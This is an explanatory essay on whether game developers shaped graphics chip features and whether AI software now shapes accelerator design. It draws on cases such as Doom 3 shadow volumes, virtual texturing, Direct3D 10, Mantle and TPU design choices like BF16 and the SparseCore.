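# Did game developers steer graphics chips, and is AI software now steering chip design?

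## What it would mean for software demand to steer chip design

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Chip companies first sold GPUs for playing three-dimensional games on personal computers. Scientists later ran simulations on them, and AI researchers used them to train neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions or billions of stored numbers. AI researchers now also use AI accelerators, chips designed mainly for neural networks, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU.

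Software demand steers chip design if developers' needs lead a chip to have a feature that it would otherwise lack or get later. A good match between chip and program does not show this, because the programmer may have written for the chip at hand. This applies both to the claim that game developers shaped the GPU, which seems natural because games came first and the chips suited them, and to the claim that AI developers are now shaping the next few years' chips.

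Whether software demand steers chip design matters for forecasting AI. If developers' needs shape chips after a fairly regular delay, today's AI research is evidence about the chips that will be on sale in a few years. If chip design changes for other reasons and software adapts, better evidence comes from factories and from chip companies' plans for which designs to release and when. *Research topic*, an undated list of open questions from the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, includes how hardware and software progress interact, and notes that little work seemed to exist on how AI depends on the two. AI Impacts suggested looking for applications whose hardware stayed constant and then jumped, but warned that such cases are probably hard to find and interpret. Its example of an interaction was hardware progress encouraging software progress, so influence in the other direction needs separate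 evidence.

### What the chip calculates

A game describes a scene as a mesh of triangles. To place one corner of a triangle on the screen, the chip multiplies the corner's position by a 4×4 grid of numbers (a matrix), then divides to get the perspective right. *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)*, a 2021 history by Dally, Keckler and Kirk (two Nvidia engineers and the company's former chief scientist), describes both steps. The matrix step takes 16 multiplications, so a scene with 100,000 corners, redrawn 60 times a second, needs 96 million multiplications a second before the chip colours any pixels. The calculation for each corner doesn't depend on the others, so a chip with many multipliers can handle many corners at once.

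A neural network needs much the same arithmetic. Each layer multiplies a list of inputs by a matrix of weights, the numbers the network has learned. With 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, one pass through a layer takes about 16.8 million multiplications, and these too can run side by side. So a chip could suit neural networks quite well even if no AI developer had asked for anything.

Designers must also choose number formats, which set how many bits the chip uses for each number and how it divides them. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its range, and a fraction that sets its precision. Shorter formats save memory. They also save silicon, because a multiplier pairs every bit of one fraction with every bit of the other, including the implied leading 1 in each.

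| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Bit pairs per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 11 | 52 | about 2 × 10³⁰⁸ | 2,809 |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3 × 10³⁸ | 576 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 121 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3 × 10³⁸ | 64 |

Many scientific simulations need FP64. Neural networks can work with much less precision, but they need to represent a wide range of values, so Google gave BF16 the same exponent as FP32 and a very short fraction. FP8 and FP4 use even fewer bits. A chip company that uses chip area for one of these formats has less left for the rest, so its choice favours some users over others.

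Multipliers are useful only if numbers reach them. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its memory, has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), TPU v2, from 2017, could do 46 trillion BF16 operations and read 700 billion bytes a second, which works out to about 66 operations per byte. Ironwood, from 2025, can do 2,307 trillion operations and read 7,300 billion bytes a second, or about 316 operations per byte. Since a BF16 number takes two bytes, Ironwood's multipliers sit idle some of the time unless a program does about 630 operations for each number it reads. A developer whose program does fewer may gain more from extra bandwidth than from extra multipliers.

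### How a feature gets onto a chip

Chip design starts with choosing target workloads, the programs the chip should run well. Architects simulate candidate designs on those programs and decide how to divide up the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Engineers then turn the plan into detailed circuits and check them. At tape-out they send the finished design to the factory, and changes after that are slow and expensive. The chips are then produced and installed. Jouppi and colleagues say the whole process takes two to three years for an accelerator, so choosing the workloads means predicting what people will be running by then.

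A chip's die has limited area, so each feature leaves less room for others. Nvidia's A100 GPU of 2020 measures 826 square millimetres, which was as large as the factory's printing equipment allowed. The survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that more on-chip memory reduces traffic to outside memory but takes area and may slow the clock. Designers can also save area by leaving features out. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017), Google's account of its first TPU, attributes the chip's small die partly to the omission of general-purpose features.

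*Google's Training Chips Revealed* (Norrie, Patil and colleagues, 2020) describes one such decision. The TPU v2 team compared three ways of arranging the same number of multipliers. One 256×256 grid did the most work per number fetched, but much of it sat idle on real programs. The team chose four 128×128 grids, which raised utilisation to 1.6 times that of the single grid but halved the work per number fetched. Sixteen 64×64 grids would have halved the work per number fetched again, while raising utilisation only to 1.7 times that of the single grid.

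Software demand enters chip design through the share of buyers whose software would benefit from a feature. Suppose a proposed feature would take up 3% of a chip and speed up software run by 30% of buyers by 12%, with no gain for the rest. The average gain would be 0.30 × 12% = 3.6%. Using the same area for more of the chip's ordinary units would give every buyer a gain of about 3%, so the feature would be slightly better. If only 15% of buyers could use the feature, its average gain would fall to 1.8% and the ordinary units would be the better choice, even though those buyers would still gain 12%. The break-even share is 25%.

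This reasoning follows *The KILL Rule for Multicore*, a 2007 paper by Agarwal and Levy on chips with many processor cores. Their rule is to enlarge part of a core only if each 1% of extra area brings at least 1% of extra performance, because otherwise using the area for more cores would improve performance more. In their video-decoding example, growing each core's cache (a small store of recently used data) from 512 bytes to 2 kilobytes increased the core's area by 3% and its performance by 325%. Growing it from 8 to 16 kilobytes increased area by 14% and performance by 7%, which fails the rule. For a chip with several uses, they suggest averaging over a suite of test programs.

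Developers influence the design through that average, which need not count every buyer equally. If the 15% of buyers in the example bring in 40% of the revenue, and the company weights its test programs by revenue, the average gain becomes 4.8% and the company includes the feature after all. Developers can therefore affect a design without speaking to its designers, provided that they are numerous enough or spend enough. This arithmetic is too simple, because it ignores power, engineering time and the chance that a feature attracts new buyers.

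Google made a real decision of this kind when it built the SparseCore, a unit in its training TPUs that takes about 5% of the die and 5% of the power. The unit was designed for recommendation models, which choose advertisements and videos. According to Jouppi and colleagues, these models made up 61% of the TPU workload in 2016 and about 25% in 2022. Under the simple rule, a 5% feature needs to speed them up by about 8% at the 2016 share and by 20% at the 2022 share. As that share fell, Google also used the SparseCore for other jobs, such as combining results from many chips, so someone who saw only its uses in 2026 could easily misjudge why it was built.

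### Explanations that compete with steering

Economists have argued about a general version of this question since at least the 1960s. Some hold that users' needs prompt inventions (demand-pull), while others hold that science and engineering first make something possible and applications follow (technology-push).

For a time, the evidence seemed to favor demand-pull. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed the main empirical studies and found them seriously flawed. Most used "demand" so broadly that it covered quite different influences. Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, give the example of a 1969 study by Meyers and Marquis, who traced 45% of innovations mainly to market factors, 30% to manufacturing and 21% to a technical opportunity. Meyers and Marquis then added the manufacturing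 cases to the market ones and classed three-quarters of the innovations as responses to demand.

Mowery and Rosenberg also objected that researchers had picked cases by their outcome. Successful products nearly always meet some need, so a sample of successes will make demand look decisive. They thought demand was necessary but far from sufficient. They wanted researchers to meet a stricter standard by showing that the demand curve a firm faces had shifted, meaning that buyers would now take more of the product at a given price.

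The same complaint applies to histories of graphics hardware. *The Eras of GPU Development* (2025), from the computer graphics association SIGGRAPH, says that demand for processing power "has always driven advancements in graphics technology". That may be true, but buyers of nearly every kind of chip want more processing power, so such a general demand cannot explain why a GPU got one feature and not another.

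Technology-push works in chips because factories have for decades fitted more transistors onto each die, so a circuit with a fixed number of transistors takes a shrinking share of it. If the die holds twice as many transistors, the feature that only 15% of buyers could use takes 1.5% of the die instead of 3%, and an average gain of 1.8% is enough to justify including it. Designers then add the feature even though demand for it hasn't changed. The balance between push and pull can also change over time. Kim and Lee modelled the world market for DRAM memory chips and found that push dominated in the early stages and pull later.

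A third possibility is selection after the fact. Chips vary, developers try things, and the software that happens to fit the available chips does well, a pattern some researchers call the hardware lottery. In hindsight, the fit can look planned. In 2026, Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, account for 74% of the work on Google's training TPUs, and those chips still follow the basic layout of TPU v2. But Google was already using TPU v2 in 2017, when the Transformer was first published, so nobody can have asked for that layout in order to run Transformers. Norrie and colleagues do list good performance on new workloads among the team's goals, so the fit was not pure luck. The designers aimed at a broad class of programs, which turned out to include Transformers.

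### Lead users

A few buyers may know what they will need, even if most do not. In *Predicting the Source of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) defines lead users as people who face a need months or years before most of the market does and who stand to benefit greatly from a solution. He proposes that they could serve as a "need-forecasting laboratory".

He and his colleague Glen Urban tried this on software for designing circuit boards. They surveyed 136 users, 38 of whom they classed as lead users. Of the lead users, 87% had built their own design system, against 1% of the rest. This contrast is weaker evidence than the next step, because having built a system was the best predictor of which group a respondent fell into. In that next step, experts from five lead-user firms specified an improved system, and the researchers presented it to a wider group of users alongside three alternatives.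 Among 71 usable replies, 78.6% ranked the lead users' system first and 4.9% chose the best commercial product. The replies came from only 41% of those asked, and they record stated preferences, not purchases.

The lead-user idea needs adjusting for chips. Von Hippel and Urban (1988) report earlier findings that users had developed 82% of the commercial scientific instruments in one sample. Few software developers can make their own chip, but they can imitate a missing feature in software, and this slow workaround leaves a dated record of the need. Google went further and built its own chip. A lead user may foresee a feature without causing it, so foresight is enough for forecasting but doesn't show that software steered the design.

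### Four tests for steering

The most basic test is whether the need came before the feature. A paper, a talk or a software workaround from before the design was fixed counts strongly against selection after the fact. But it is weak evidence that the need caused the feature, since somebody has usually asked for almost anything a chip might do. The need is also hard to date. Chidamber and Kon quote a British team, led by Langrish, whose members shared the same facts about an innovation but disagreed about where it had originated.

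Technology-push is a more plausible explanation for a feature that uses little chip area, power, money or engineers' time, because companies will add such a feature with little prompting. They need a reason to add one that uses a lot of these resources, but that reason could be a customer's request, a rival's product or an executive's hunch.

Evidence that the feature left other users worse off is harder to find but more telling. General progress in manufacturing can benefit everyone, so a design that serves one group worse than an available alternative suggests that the company weighed its customers against each other. Yazdanbakhsh (2025) makes this kind of claim in *Beyond Moore's Law*, writing that roadmaps now favour AI even at the expense of traditional scientific computing. Even then, the company may have been betting on a future market before any customers there had asked for anything.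 Software demand can also steer design without hurting anyone, if a feature that one group wanted also helps the rest.

Finally, the intended software should have benefited from the feature. If it didn't, the designers either had something else in mind or misjudged the need, though a misjudged need may still have steered the chip. A benefit is easy to find and to read too much into, because developers rewrite their programs to suit whatever chip they have. It is fairer to measure the benefit on programs that existed before the feature.

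Passing all four tests would make a good circumstantial case that software steered the design, but the chip might have had the feature anyway. The best evidence on that is a comparable chip from a company with different customers. The tests can also miss real influence, as BF16 shows. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, recounts that Google's software already stored FP32 numbers in a shortened, 16-bit form before any TPU supported the format, so the need came first. Existing software also gained, since it got identical results on the new chip. But the format saved multiplier hardware, so it is hard to call it a sacrifice, and a chip built for neural networks had few other users to disappoint. BF16 therefore strictly passes only two of the four tests, yet Jouppi, who helped design the chip, gives compatibility with existing software as the most important reason for choosing it.

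## How game developers got features into graphics chips

Google could fit BF16 to its own software because its programmers and chip designers worked for the same company. Game developers didn't work for the chip companies, so their needs reached chip designers in other ways. A few famous programmers asked the chip companies directly. Many more had some say, through Microsoft, in the API (application programming interface), the agreed set of commands that games use to control a chip. Console makers also asked developers what they wanted, then ordered chips to their own specifications.

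### Asking directly

The best-documented requests come from John Carmack, then the lead programmer of id Software, the studio behind Doom and Quake. Carmack published long working notes, some addressed to chip companies. In one, copied on the forum of the retailer Overclockers UK, he asked for 16-bit floating-point colours, a format known as FP16, throughout the chip. He complained that chips stored brightness as a number between 0 and 1, while light in a real scene has no upper limit.

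This was a demanding request because it required 64-bit pixels. *AMD's Unified Shader GPU History* (Peddie, 2023) reports that Microsoft's DirectX 9 later supported floating-point colour at up to 32 bits per component. Game developers may have steered this change, but the order of events fits equally well with the possibility that anyone working on realistic lighting could see that the old range was too small.

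Carmack also tried to keep features off chips. In a June 2002 note, reposted by the forum user HP (2002) in *We are back*, he praised how the chip company Matrox had implemented displacement mapping, a technique that adds detail by moving points on a surface. He doubted id would use it, but hoped it would kill off a rival design he disliked.

These notes show more about what one lead user wanted than about what he caused. In *John Carmack Quakecon 2004 Keynote*, Carmack (2004) said he had chosen the design of Doom 3's graphics more than four years earlier and that it had turned out pretty well given how the hardware evolved. Someone who had dictated the hardware would probably not put it that way. Following particular features from request to chip can show more about his influence, and Carmack's name comes up in two well-known cases.

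### Shadows in Doom 3

When an object blocks a lamp, it keeps light out of a region of space behind it, which graphics programmers call a shadow volume. They can tell whether a visible point is in shadow by following an imaginary line from the player's eye to the point, adding 1 each time the line enters a shadow volume and subtracting 1 each time it leaves one. If the line enters three volumes and leaves all three, the count ends at 0 and the point is lit. If it leaves only one of them, the count ends at 2 and the point lies in two shadows.

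The chip does this count without tracing any lines. It keeps a small whole number for each pixel in a memory area called the stencil buffer. It first draws the scene to record the depth of the visible surface at each pixel, then draws the sides of the shadow volumes invisibly. At each pixel, it counts only the sides in front of the visible surface, adding 1 for each side that faces the player and subtracting 1 for each side that faces away.

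The method fails when the player walks into a shadow. Graphics chips discard anything too close to the viewpoint, so part of the volume's surface goes missing and the count comes out wrong. Carmack (2000), in *John Carmack on shadow volumes*, reports that either most of the screen fell into "negative shadow" or most of the shadows disappeared. He first tried to cut the volumes at the viewpoint and close the holes with extra triangles, but the geometry became ugly. Then he drew the volumes an extra time to measure how many surfaces were missing, and started the count from that number. When he wrote out the drawing steps in order, he saw that several of them cancelled out. The remaining steps counted the surfaces behind the visible point instead of those in front of it. Surfaces discarded near the viewpoint don't affect this count, but it works only if the volumes have closed ends.

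Others had the idea before Carmack. In their talk *Optimized Stencil Shadow Volumes*, Nvidia engineers Everitt and Kilgard trace shadow volumes to Frank Crow in 1977 and the stencil-buffer version to a 1991 article by Heidmann. They also list slides from March 1999 in which Dietrich proposed counting behind the visible point. They credit Carmack with the first detailed discussion of why the two ways of counting are equivalent.

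Shadow volumes required a lot of processing, though. Carmack estimated that they needed up to three times as many triangles as the original model for each light, or less than twice as many with some optimisation. The pixel work could be much heavier. A light shining sideways through the bars of a jail cell produces many long, thin volumes that overlap across most of the screen, and the chip has to process every layer.

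Much of that work is useless because a lamp's light has a limited range. If the visible surface at a pixel is well in front of that range or well beyond it, the lamp doesn't light the surface, so the shadow count there doesn't matter. Games could already limit the work to a rectangle on the screen around the lamp. The depth bounds test adds a limit in the third dimension. According to Nvidia's specification for the feature, *EXT_depth_bounds_test* (2003), the game supplies a minimum and a maximum depth. The chip then skips any pixel whose stored depth lies outside that range, regardless of the depth of the shadow surface.

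Suppose a lamp lights only surfaces with stored depths between 0.94 and 0.98, on a scale where 0 is nearest and 1 is farthest. A shadow volume covers 300,000 pixels, and the chip has to draw both its front and its back.

| Visible surface | Stored depth | Pixels covered | Operations without the test | Operations with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar near the player | 0.90 | 60,000 | 120,000 | 0 |
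| Crate under the lamp | 0.95 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Floor around the lamp | 0.97 | 60,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Far wall | 0.99 | 150,000 | 300,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 300,000 | 600,000 | 180,000 |

The test skips 70% of the shadow-drawing operations in this invented scene. The effect on the game's speed depends on how much of each frame's time went to drawing shadows. If it was 40%, the frame would take at most 28% less time, and if it was 10%, at most 7% less. If the chip was already waiting for the computer's main processor, the player would see no difference.

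Nvidia put the test into the GeForce FX 5900, released in 2003, and sold it as UltraShadow. In *The NV35 Doom3 Advantage*, Altavilla (2003) asked why Nvidia's chips were beating rival ATI's in early Doom 3 benchmarks. Brian Burke, a public relations manager at Nvidia, credited UltraShadow. He said the benefit depended on the scene and the number of lights but "can be up to 30% in some cases".

That answer can't be complete, because the benchmarks also showed a clear lead for the NV30, the previous GeForce FX chip, which Nvidia's specification doesn't list among the chips that support the test. Just after Doom 3 came out in 2004, an interviewer for the graphics website Beyond3D told Carmack that switching the test on seemed to have no effect on two generations of Nvidia chips. Carmack replied that Nvidia claimed some improvement, perhaps with unreleased drivers, but that it was "not a big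 deal one way or another".

Both men may have been right. Burke gave a best case, and Carmack was talking about the game as people played it. In the same interview, Carmack said that the graphics driver and the preparation of characters and shadows on the main processor took up significant time in Doom 3's benchmark runs. The depth bounds test doesn't speed up any of that work.

The need therefore came at least three years before the depth bounds test, and it reached Nvidia by email. Carmack had sent his account of shadow volumes to Mark Kilgard, the Nvidia engineer who later gave the talk with Everitt and who is listed as a contact in the specification. In the email, Carmack described an algorithm and its computational demands but didn't ask for a depth bounds test. Kilgard was also working on the problem himself, and had circulated a paper on stencil shadows in March 1999.

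It is hard to judge how much effort the feature took Nvidia. Burke said that the company had modified several units of the chip. But according to the specification, a chip that already keeps rough depth limits for whole blocks of the screen can use them to reject pixels, so adding the feature may have taken little effort. There is no sign that it hurt anyone else. Doom 3, the game Nvidia used to advertise the feature, benefited in some scenes at best.

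ATI sold to the same players as Nvidia. Burke said that ATI's chips lacked depth bounds but supported two-sided stencil testing, which lets a chip process the fronts and backs of shadow volumes in one pass. He added that Nvidia's pending patent would make depth bounds difficult to copy. Shadow volumes therefore probably influenced both companies' chips a little, and Nvidia went further by adding depth bounds for an advantage it could advertise. Nvidia continued this work in later chips. *UltraShadow II Technology*, an Nvidia product page illustrated with pictures from Doom 3, advertises a fourfold speed-up in shadow-volume passes for the GeForce 6 and 7.

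### Virtual texturing

A texture is an image that a game stretches over a surface, and its dots are called texels. By 2000 textures were overflowing the memory on graphics cards. In a note quoted in Beyond3D's *Virtual Texturing explained*, Carmack calculated how much of that memory a game needed. He estimated that a textured surface needs about one texel for every three pixels drawn, since chips use smaller copies of a texture for distant surfaces. Six layers of texture over the whole screen would therefore need two texels per pixel, or about 1.6 million on a screen of 1024 by 768, which cards had room for.

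Cards loaded each texture whole, so drawing 16 pixels of a distant wall could mean fetching all 12 megabytes of its texture. Drivers made the problem worse by discarding whichever texture the game had used least recently. If a frame needed 14 megabytes of textures and the card had room for only 12, the driver kept discarding textures just before the game needed them again. It reloaded all 14 megabytes every frame instead of the 2 that didn't fit.

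Carmack wanted graphics chips to manage their memory the way computers do, splitting textures into small pages and fetching only those in use. "Virtualized video card local memory is The Right Thing," he wrote in April 2000 (quoted in the forum thread *Carmack's MegaTextures*). Tim Sweeney of Epic Games, which made the rival Unreal engine, told Shimpi that he and Carmack had been pushing card makers to do this "for a very long time" (*3DLabs' P10 Visual Processing Unit*, 2002).

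Sweeney was commenting on the P10, a 3Dlabs chip that could fetch a block of 256 by 256 texels instead of a whole texture. Beyond3D's *The solution* describes an earlier 3Dlabs design that used 4-kilobyte pages. Developers had asked for this feature, but it made little difference to games because 3Dlabs sold mostly to professional users, so a game that relied on it would have had few buyers.

id wrote the feature in software instead. Games had used software virtual texturing since 2007, starting with Enemy Territory: Quake Wars, write Obert, van Waveren and Sellers (2012), in *Virtual Texturing in Software and Hardware*, a course taught jointly by id and the chip company AMD. id's own RAGE followed. Some of RAGE's textures measured 128K by 128K texels (K being 1,024), which would fill 64 gigabytes.

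*Software Virtual Textures* (van Waveren, 2012) explains how the scheme works and what overhead it adds. The game cuts its enormous texture into pages of 128 by 128 texels and keeps about a thousand of them in a pool on the graphics card. To colour a pixel, the shader (the small program that the chip runs for that pixel) looks up where the right page is in the pool, converts the address and reads the texel. If the page hasn't arrived yet, the shader uses a blurrier version, so the game never has to wait.

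The look-up table for a million pages takes 21.3 megabytes in its simplest form. Van Waveren gives a version that takes 2.7 megabytes but needs an extra look-up, and another that takes 5.3 megabytes and avoids it. Pages also need borders, because the chip blends neighbouring texels to smooth the image and pages that are neighbours in the game's texture usually aren't neighbours in the pool. RAGE gave each page a border of four texels on every side, which left 120 by 120 texels for the picture and used 12% of the space.

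AMD's Radeon HD 7000 chips, which launched just as these methods were published, moved the work into hardware under the name partially resident textures. The chip keeps the table, converts the addresses, and signals the shader when a page is missing. The comparison below of the software and hardware versions combines what Obert and colleagues taught in 2012 with a talk van Waveren gave a year later.

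| | Software | AMD's hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Address conversion | Shader code | Built in |
| Texture reads per texel | Two, one after the other | One |
| Page borders | Needed | Not needed |
| Room for loaded pages | One pool texture | All free video memory |
| Largest texture | 256K × 256K or more | 16K × 16K |

The last row was a serious problem for id. At the 2012 course, AMD described the feature as almost a drop-in replacement for the software version, except that the maximum texture size hadn't grown. Covering one of RAGE's largest textures would take 64 hardware textures. The team still got RAGE running on the hardware as a demonstration.

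By 2013 id had enough experience to ask, in a slide heading in van Waveren's *High Quality Software and Hardware Virtual Textures*, "Are PRTs worth the trouble?" Van Waveren listed their advantages as no borders, more room for pages, and proper smoothing of surfaces seen at an angle. He also listed problems: many players' chips lacked the feature, so a game had to support both the software and hardware versions, and the pages on RAGE's discs had borders that the hardware version didn't need. id could ship everything twice; stretch the 120-texel pictures to 128, which blurred them; stitch new pages together during play, which slowed the game; or convert everything at installation, which risked further damage to the compressed images.

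Memory management was also awkward. The game had to load and unpack a page before it could call the driver to store it, and only that call showed whether there was room. Van Waveren said that new API commands to fix this were coming.

id seems to have stayed with software. The *doom 2016 graphics study* (2016), an outsider's analysis of the 2016 version of Doom, found the game filling very large storage textures with tiles of 128 by 128, as RAGE had done. Carmack himself had second thoughts about the technique. In a 2013 speech reported by GamingBolt, he said that id had possibly pushed it a little too early, because it barely worked on the machines of the day, though he still thought that games would end up there.

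The evidence that the need came first could hardly be better: a published argument from 2000, a second developer's testimony from 2002 and a shipped game in 2007. The website AnandTech, reviewing the first of the new Radeons, counted partially resident textures among the features that AMD had added explicitly for games and called the technology Carmack-inspired. (It said much the same of UltraShadow, calling it the first hardware version of shadow volumes, although Everitt and Kilgard date that to an experimental machine of 1985.)

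This case does less well on the other tests. Obert and colleagues explain that the feature rests on the chip's general virtual memory system, which AMD's new chips used for all their memory. AMD would probably have built most of that anyway, so the extra cost of serving id was modest, and nobody obviously lost by it. But id's software, which had inspired the feature, gained little from it, because by 2012 id had built its tools, discs and game around the workaround. AMD could hardly have avoided this by listening more carefully, since a developer who needs a feature badly enough to write it in software may no longer need the hardware version when it comes.

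### Direct3D as a specification

Developers don't want to write code for a feature such as UltraShadow when few players have it, and chip companies don't want to give it space on a chip while few games use it. An API can solve this by requiring chips to support the feature.

For a long time, APIs did not require every chip to support the same features. OpenGL, which id preferred, let chip companies publish their own additions, and programmers got access to the depth bounds test and AMD's partially resident textures that way. Direct3D, the graphics part of Microsoft's DirectX, relied on capability bits, a long list of yes-or-no values indicating what a given chip could do. Hargreaves (2010), in *Collapsing caps*, complains that some of these bits were silly. One indicated whether the chip could compare depths at all, which a three-dimensional game can hardly do without. According to Tom's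 Hardware's *What Direct3D 10 Is All About*, developers objected that ATI's and Nvidia's chips varied too much. They had to write separate code for different chips, while console developers could write for one.

Direct3D 10, released in 2006, ended chip makers' choice of which features to support. Microsoft's *API Features (Direct3D 10)* says that the company removed the old capability bits "in favor of a rich set of guaranteed functionality". A chip had to support all of the features to carry the Direct3D 10 label. According to Beyond3D, Microsoft's Sam Glassenberg expected chips to compete on performance instead of features from then on.

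The 3% feature in the earlier example was worth including only if at least a quarter of buyers could use it. Once the API requires such a feature, it is worth building even if almost nobody uses it, because a company that left it out would save a little chip area but lose every customer who wants to play the new games.

Game developers wanted uniformity and got it, which is a fairly clear success for them. Their influence on the list of features in the specification is less clear. Peddie describes the relationship between Microsoft and the chip companies as symbiotic, because the companies needed the API to expose their new features and Microsoft wanted the newest features to expose. Burke told Altavilla that Nvidia was trying to get the depth bounds test into DirectX. A feature in the specification may therefore have started with a developer, with Microsoft or with a chip company that had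 already designed it.

The specification could also keep developers from getting what they wanted. The 16K limit that spoiled AMD's feature for id came from DirectX. Van Waveren explained that DirectX also required chips to locate a point within a texel to 8 bits of precision. Finding one texel among 16,384 takes another 14 bits, and the total of 22 fits within the 24 bits of precision in an FP32 number, counting the implied leading 1. A texture 256K wide needs 18 bits to find the texel, and the total of 26 doesn't fit. Van Waveren thought id could accept less precision within the texel in exchange for larger textures, but the rule suited ordinary games, and id was only one of many customers.

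### Unified shaders

The largest change that came with Direct3D 10 was to the chip's main processing units. Earlier chips had one set of units to run the shaders for the corner points of triangles and another for pixels. On a chip with 8 corner units and 24 pixel units, a scene with 48 jobs of each kind would take the pixel units two steps and the corner units six, leaving the pixel units idle for four. If all 32 units could do either kind of job, they would finish all 96 in three steps. With 24 corner jobs and 72 pixel jobs, both designs would take three steps, so the gain from sharing depends on how far a scene departs from the mix the designers expected.

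ATI built such a chip, called Xenos, for Microsoft's Xbox 360 console, which went on sale in November 2005. Peddie writes that ATI, Nvidia and Microsoft all knew that idle units were wasteful, and that unifying them promised to make a chip at least 50% more efficient. Scheduling was the hard part, because the chip now had to assign work to each unit from moment to moment.

Xenos and Direct3D influenced each other. ATI designed the chip around Direct3D 9, and Microsoft then adapted that version for the console to cover the chip's extra capabilities. According to Peddie, Microsoft saw the benefits of unified shaders in Xenos, and this influenced its later versions of Direct3D, starting with Direct3D 10. *The Direct3D 10 System* (Blythe, 2006), Microsoft's own description, announces a common set of features for all the programmable stages. This did not require unified hardware, since a chip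 company could have built separate units with identical abilities, but there would have been little point in doing so.

Nvidia's GeForce 8800 GTX, the first PC chip to offer unified shaders through Direct3D 10, came out in November 2006, a year after the Xbox 360. AMD, which had by then bought ATI, followed in May 2007. A year is too short to design a chip of that size from scratch, so Nvidia can't have been reacting to the finished console. More likely, Microsoft's discussions with both companies and the same engineering logic led them both to unified shaders.

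In *Gameplay Stinks with RTM Vista and Current Drivers*, Tom's Hardware credits the unified design with letting the new Nvidia chip do twice the work of its predecessor. The chip also had twice as many transistors. The site counters that doubling the transistors normally brings much less than double the performance, which is fair, but this doesn't show how much of the gain came from unification.

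Shader unification is weaker evidence of game developers steering hardware than it looks. Developers had complained about uneven features, but the surviving complaints don't mention idle units. Unification was difficult because of the scheduling, and games gained from it, but engineers could see the need for it by watching their own chips. Peddie says that developers didn't even have to learn new techniques for Xenos, because the changes lay beneath the API. Game software mattered because its varying mix of work made the old design wasteful, which is a more passive role than developers asking for a change.

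### Mantle

Mantle is the clearest example of game developers changing an API. A game sends the graphics chip a draw call for each batch of objects it draws, and the layers of software between them used so much processor time per call that games had to limit the number of calls. In 2013, van Waveren made the related complaint that uploading textures through the driver could take more than 6 milliseconds of RAGE's processor time per frame. A game running at 60 frames a second has less than 17 milliseconds to do everything in each frame. He noted that console developers had been able to write directly to texture memory for years.

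That September, Johan Andersson of DICE, the studio that makes the Battlefield games, announced that DICE and AMD were building Mantle, an API to give PC games similar access. DSOGaming (2013) reported AMD's claim that Mantle could handle up to nine times as many draw calls per second as other APIs. According to bit-tech's *AMD puts Mantle 1.0 out to pasture* (2015), Electronic Arts, DICE's owner, added Mantle to Battlefield 4 in an update, and several other studios promised support.

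Mantle lasted about eighteen months. In March 2015 AMD advised developers who wanted Mantle's main benefits to use DirectX 12 or Vulkan, both of which would run on other companies' chips. Vulkan was a new API from Khronos, the industry group that also maintains OpenGL. *AMD Lays Out Future of Mantle* (Smith, 2015) calls Vulkan a derivative of Mantle.

Smith also credits Mantle with leading Microsoft to put the same core ideas into DirectX 12, a claim more open to dispute. The two APIs are similar, the dates fit, and AMD was helping to develop DirectX 12. But Microsoft made its own console, and developers had long had this kind of low-level access on it, so Microsoft hardly needed AMD to show that low-level APIs worked. Mantle may have made Microsoft move sooner. A stronger claim would need evidence of what Microsoft was planning before September 2013, which Smith doesn't offer.

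None of this added a feature to a chip. Mantle worked on every chip that used AMD's existing Graphics Core Next design, so it gave DICE better access to circuits AMD had already built. That helped DICE and perhaps helped AMD more, because an API that uses less processor time per draw call makes a game's speed depend more on the graphics chip. When retiring Mantle, Raja Koduri of AMD said that both successors would use many capabilities of AMD's design. Vulkan is one of those successors, and future chips have to run it well, so Mantle may have influenced later hardware, but only indirectly.

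### Console contracts

A console maker has much more power over a chip than any game studio. It orders tens of millions of chips with the same design, so every buyer of the console can use a feature added to that design. This makes the feature much easier to justify. The work is usually semi-custom, meaning the chip company starts from one of its existing designs and changes the parts the customer cares about.

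The Xenos chip included such changes. According to Peddie, ATI based it on its R520 design for PCs and added 10 megabytes of memory inside the chip's package. ATI also gave the chip a place to record its progress where the main processor could read it quickly, so the two could stay synchronized while exchanging data. This last feature makes sense only if one company controls both processors, because a PC graphics chip has to work with whatever processor the owner bought.

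The buyer in these contracts is the console maker, though, so developers have to persuade it first. It also has interests that developers don't always share, and may specify hardware that stops players from running unauthorised software. Sony made a point of asking developers what they wanted in the PlayStation 4, released in 2013. Mark Cerny, the console's lead architect, said their main request was a single pool of memory shared by the processor and the graphics chip, and Sony provided one.

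Cerny also had AMD change how the graphics chip accepts general computing jobs, such as physics simulation, that run alongside drawing. AMD's existing design took these jobs from two queues, while the PlayStation 4's chip takes them from 64. He wanted many parts of a game to be able to submit jobs at once, including parts that studios buy from other companies. AMD's Radeon R9 290X, a PC card that went on sale a few weeks before the console, could also take jobs from 64 queues. The release dates are too close together to show whether Sony steered AMD's PC chips or AMD was already planning the change and found a customer in Sony to share the cost.

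In 2020, Cerny described how Sony and AMD sorted such ideas for the PlayStation 5. If AMD thought one of Sony's proposals would be widely useful, it could adopt it in its general designs and sell it in PC cards too. More specialised ideas stayed in the console, and he gave the cache scrubber as an example. Developers had asked Sony above all for a solid-state drive, which can load new data in the middle of a scene. Loading data this way leaves outdated copies in the graphics chip's caches. Emptying the caches completely would slow the chip down, so the scrubbers remove only the outdated entries.

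The scrubber is about the clearest recorded case of game developers steering a chip's design. Developers asked for fast loading before the chip existed, Sony paid for circuits that AMD didn't want for its other customers, and games could use the faster drive without the slowdown. But the scrubber was used in only one console. The ideas that spread to other chips are the ones AMD expects other customers to want, and it's much harder to show that AMD adopted those because Sony asked.

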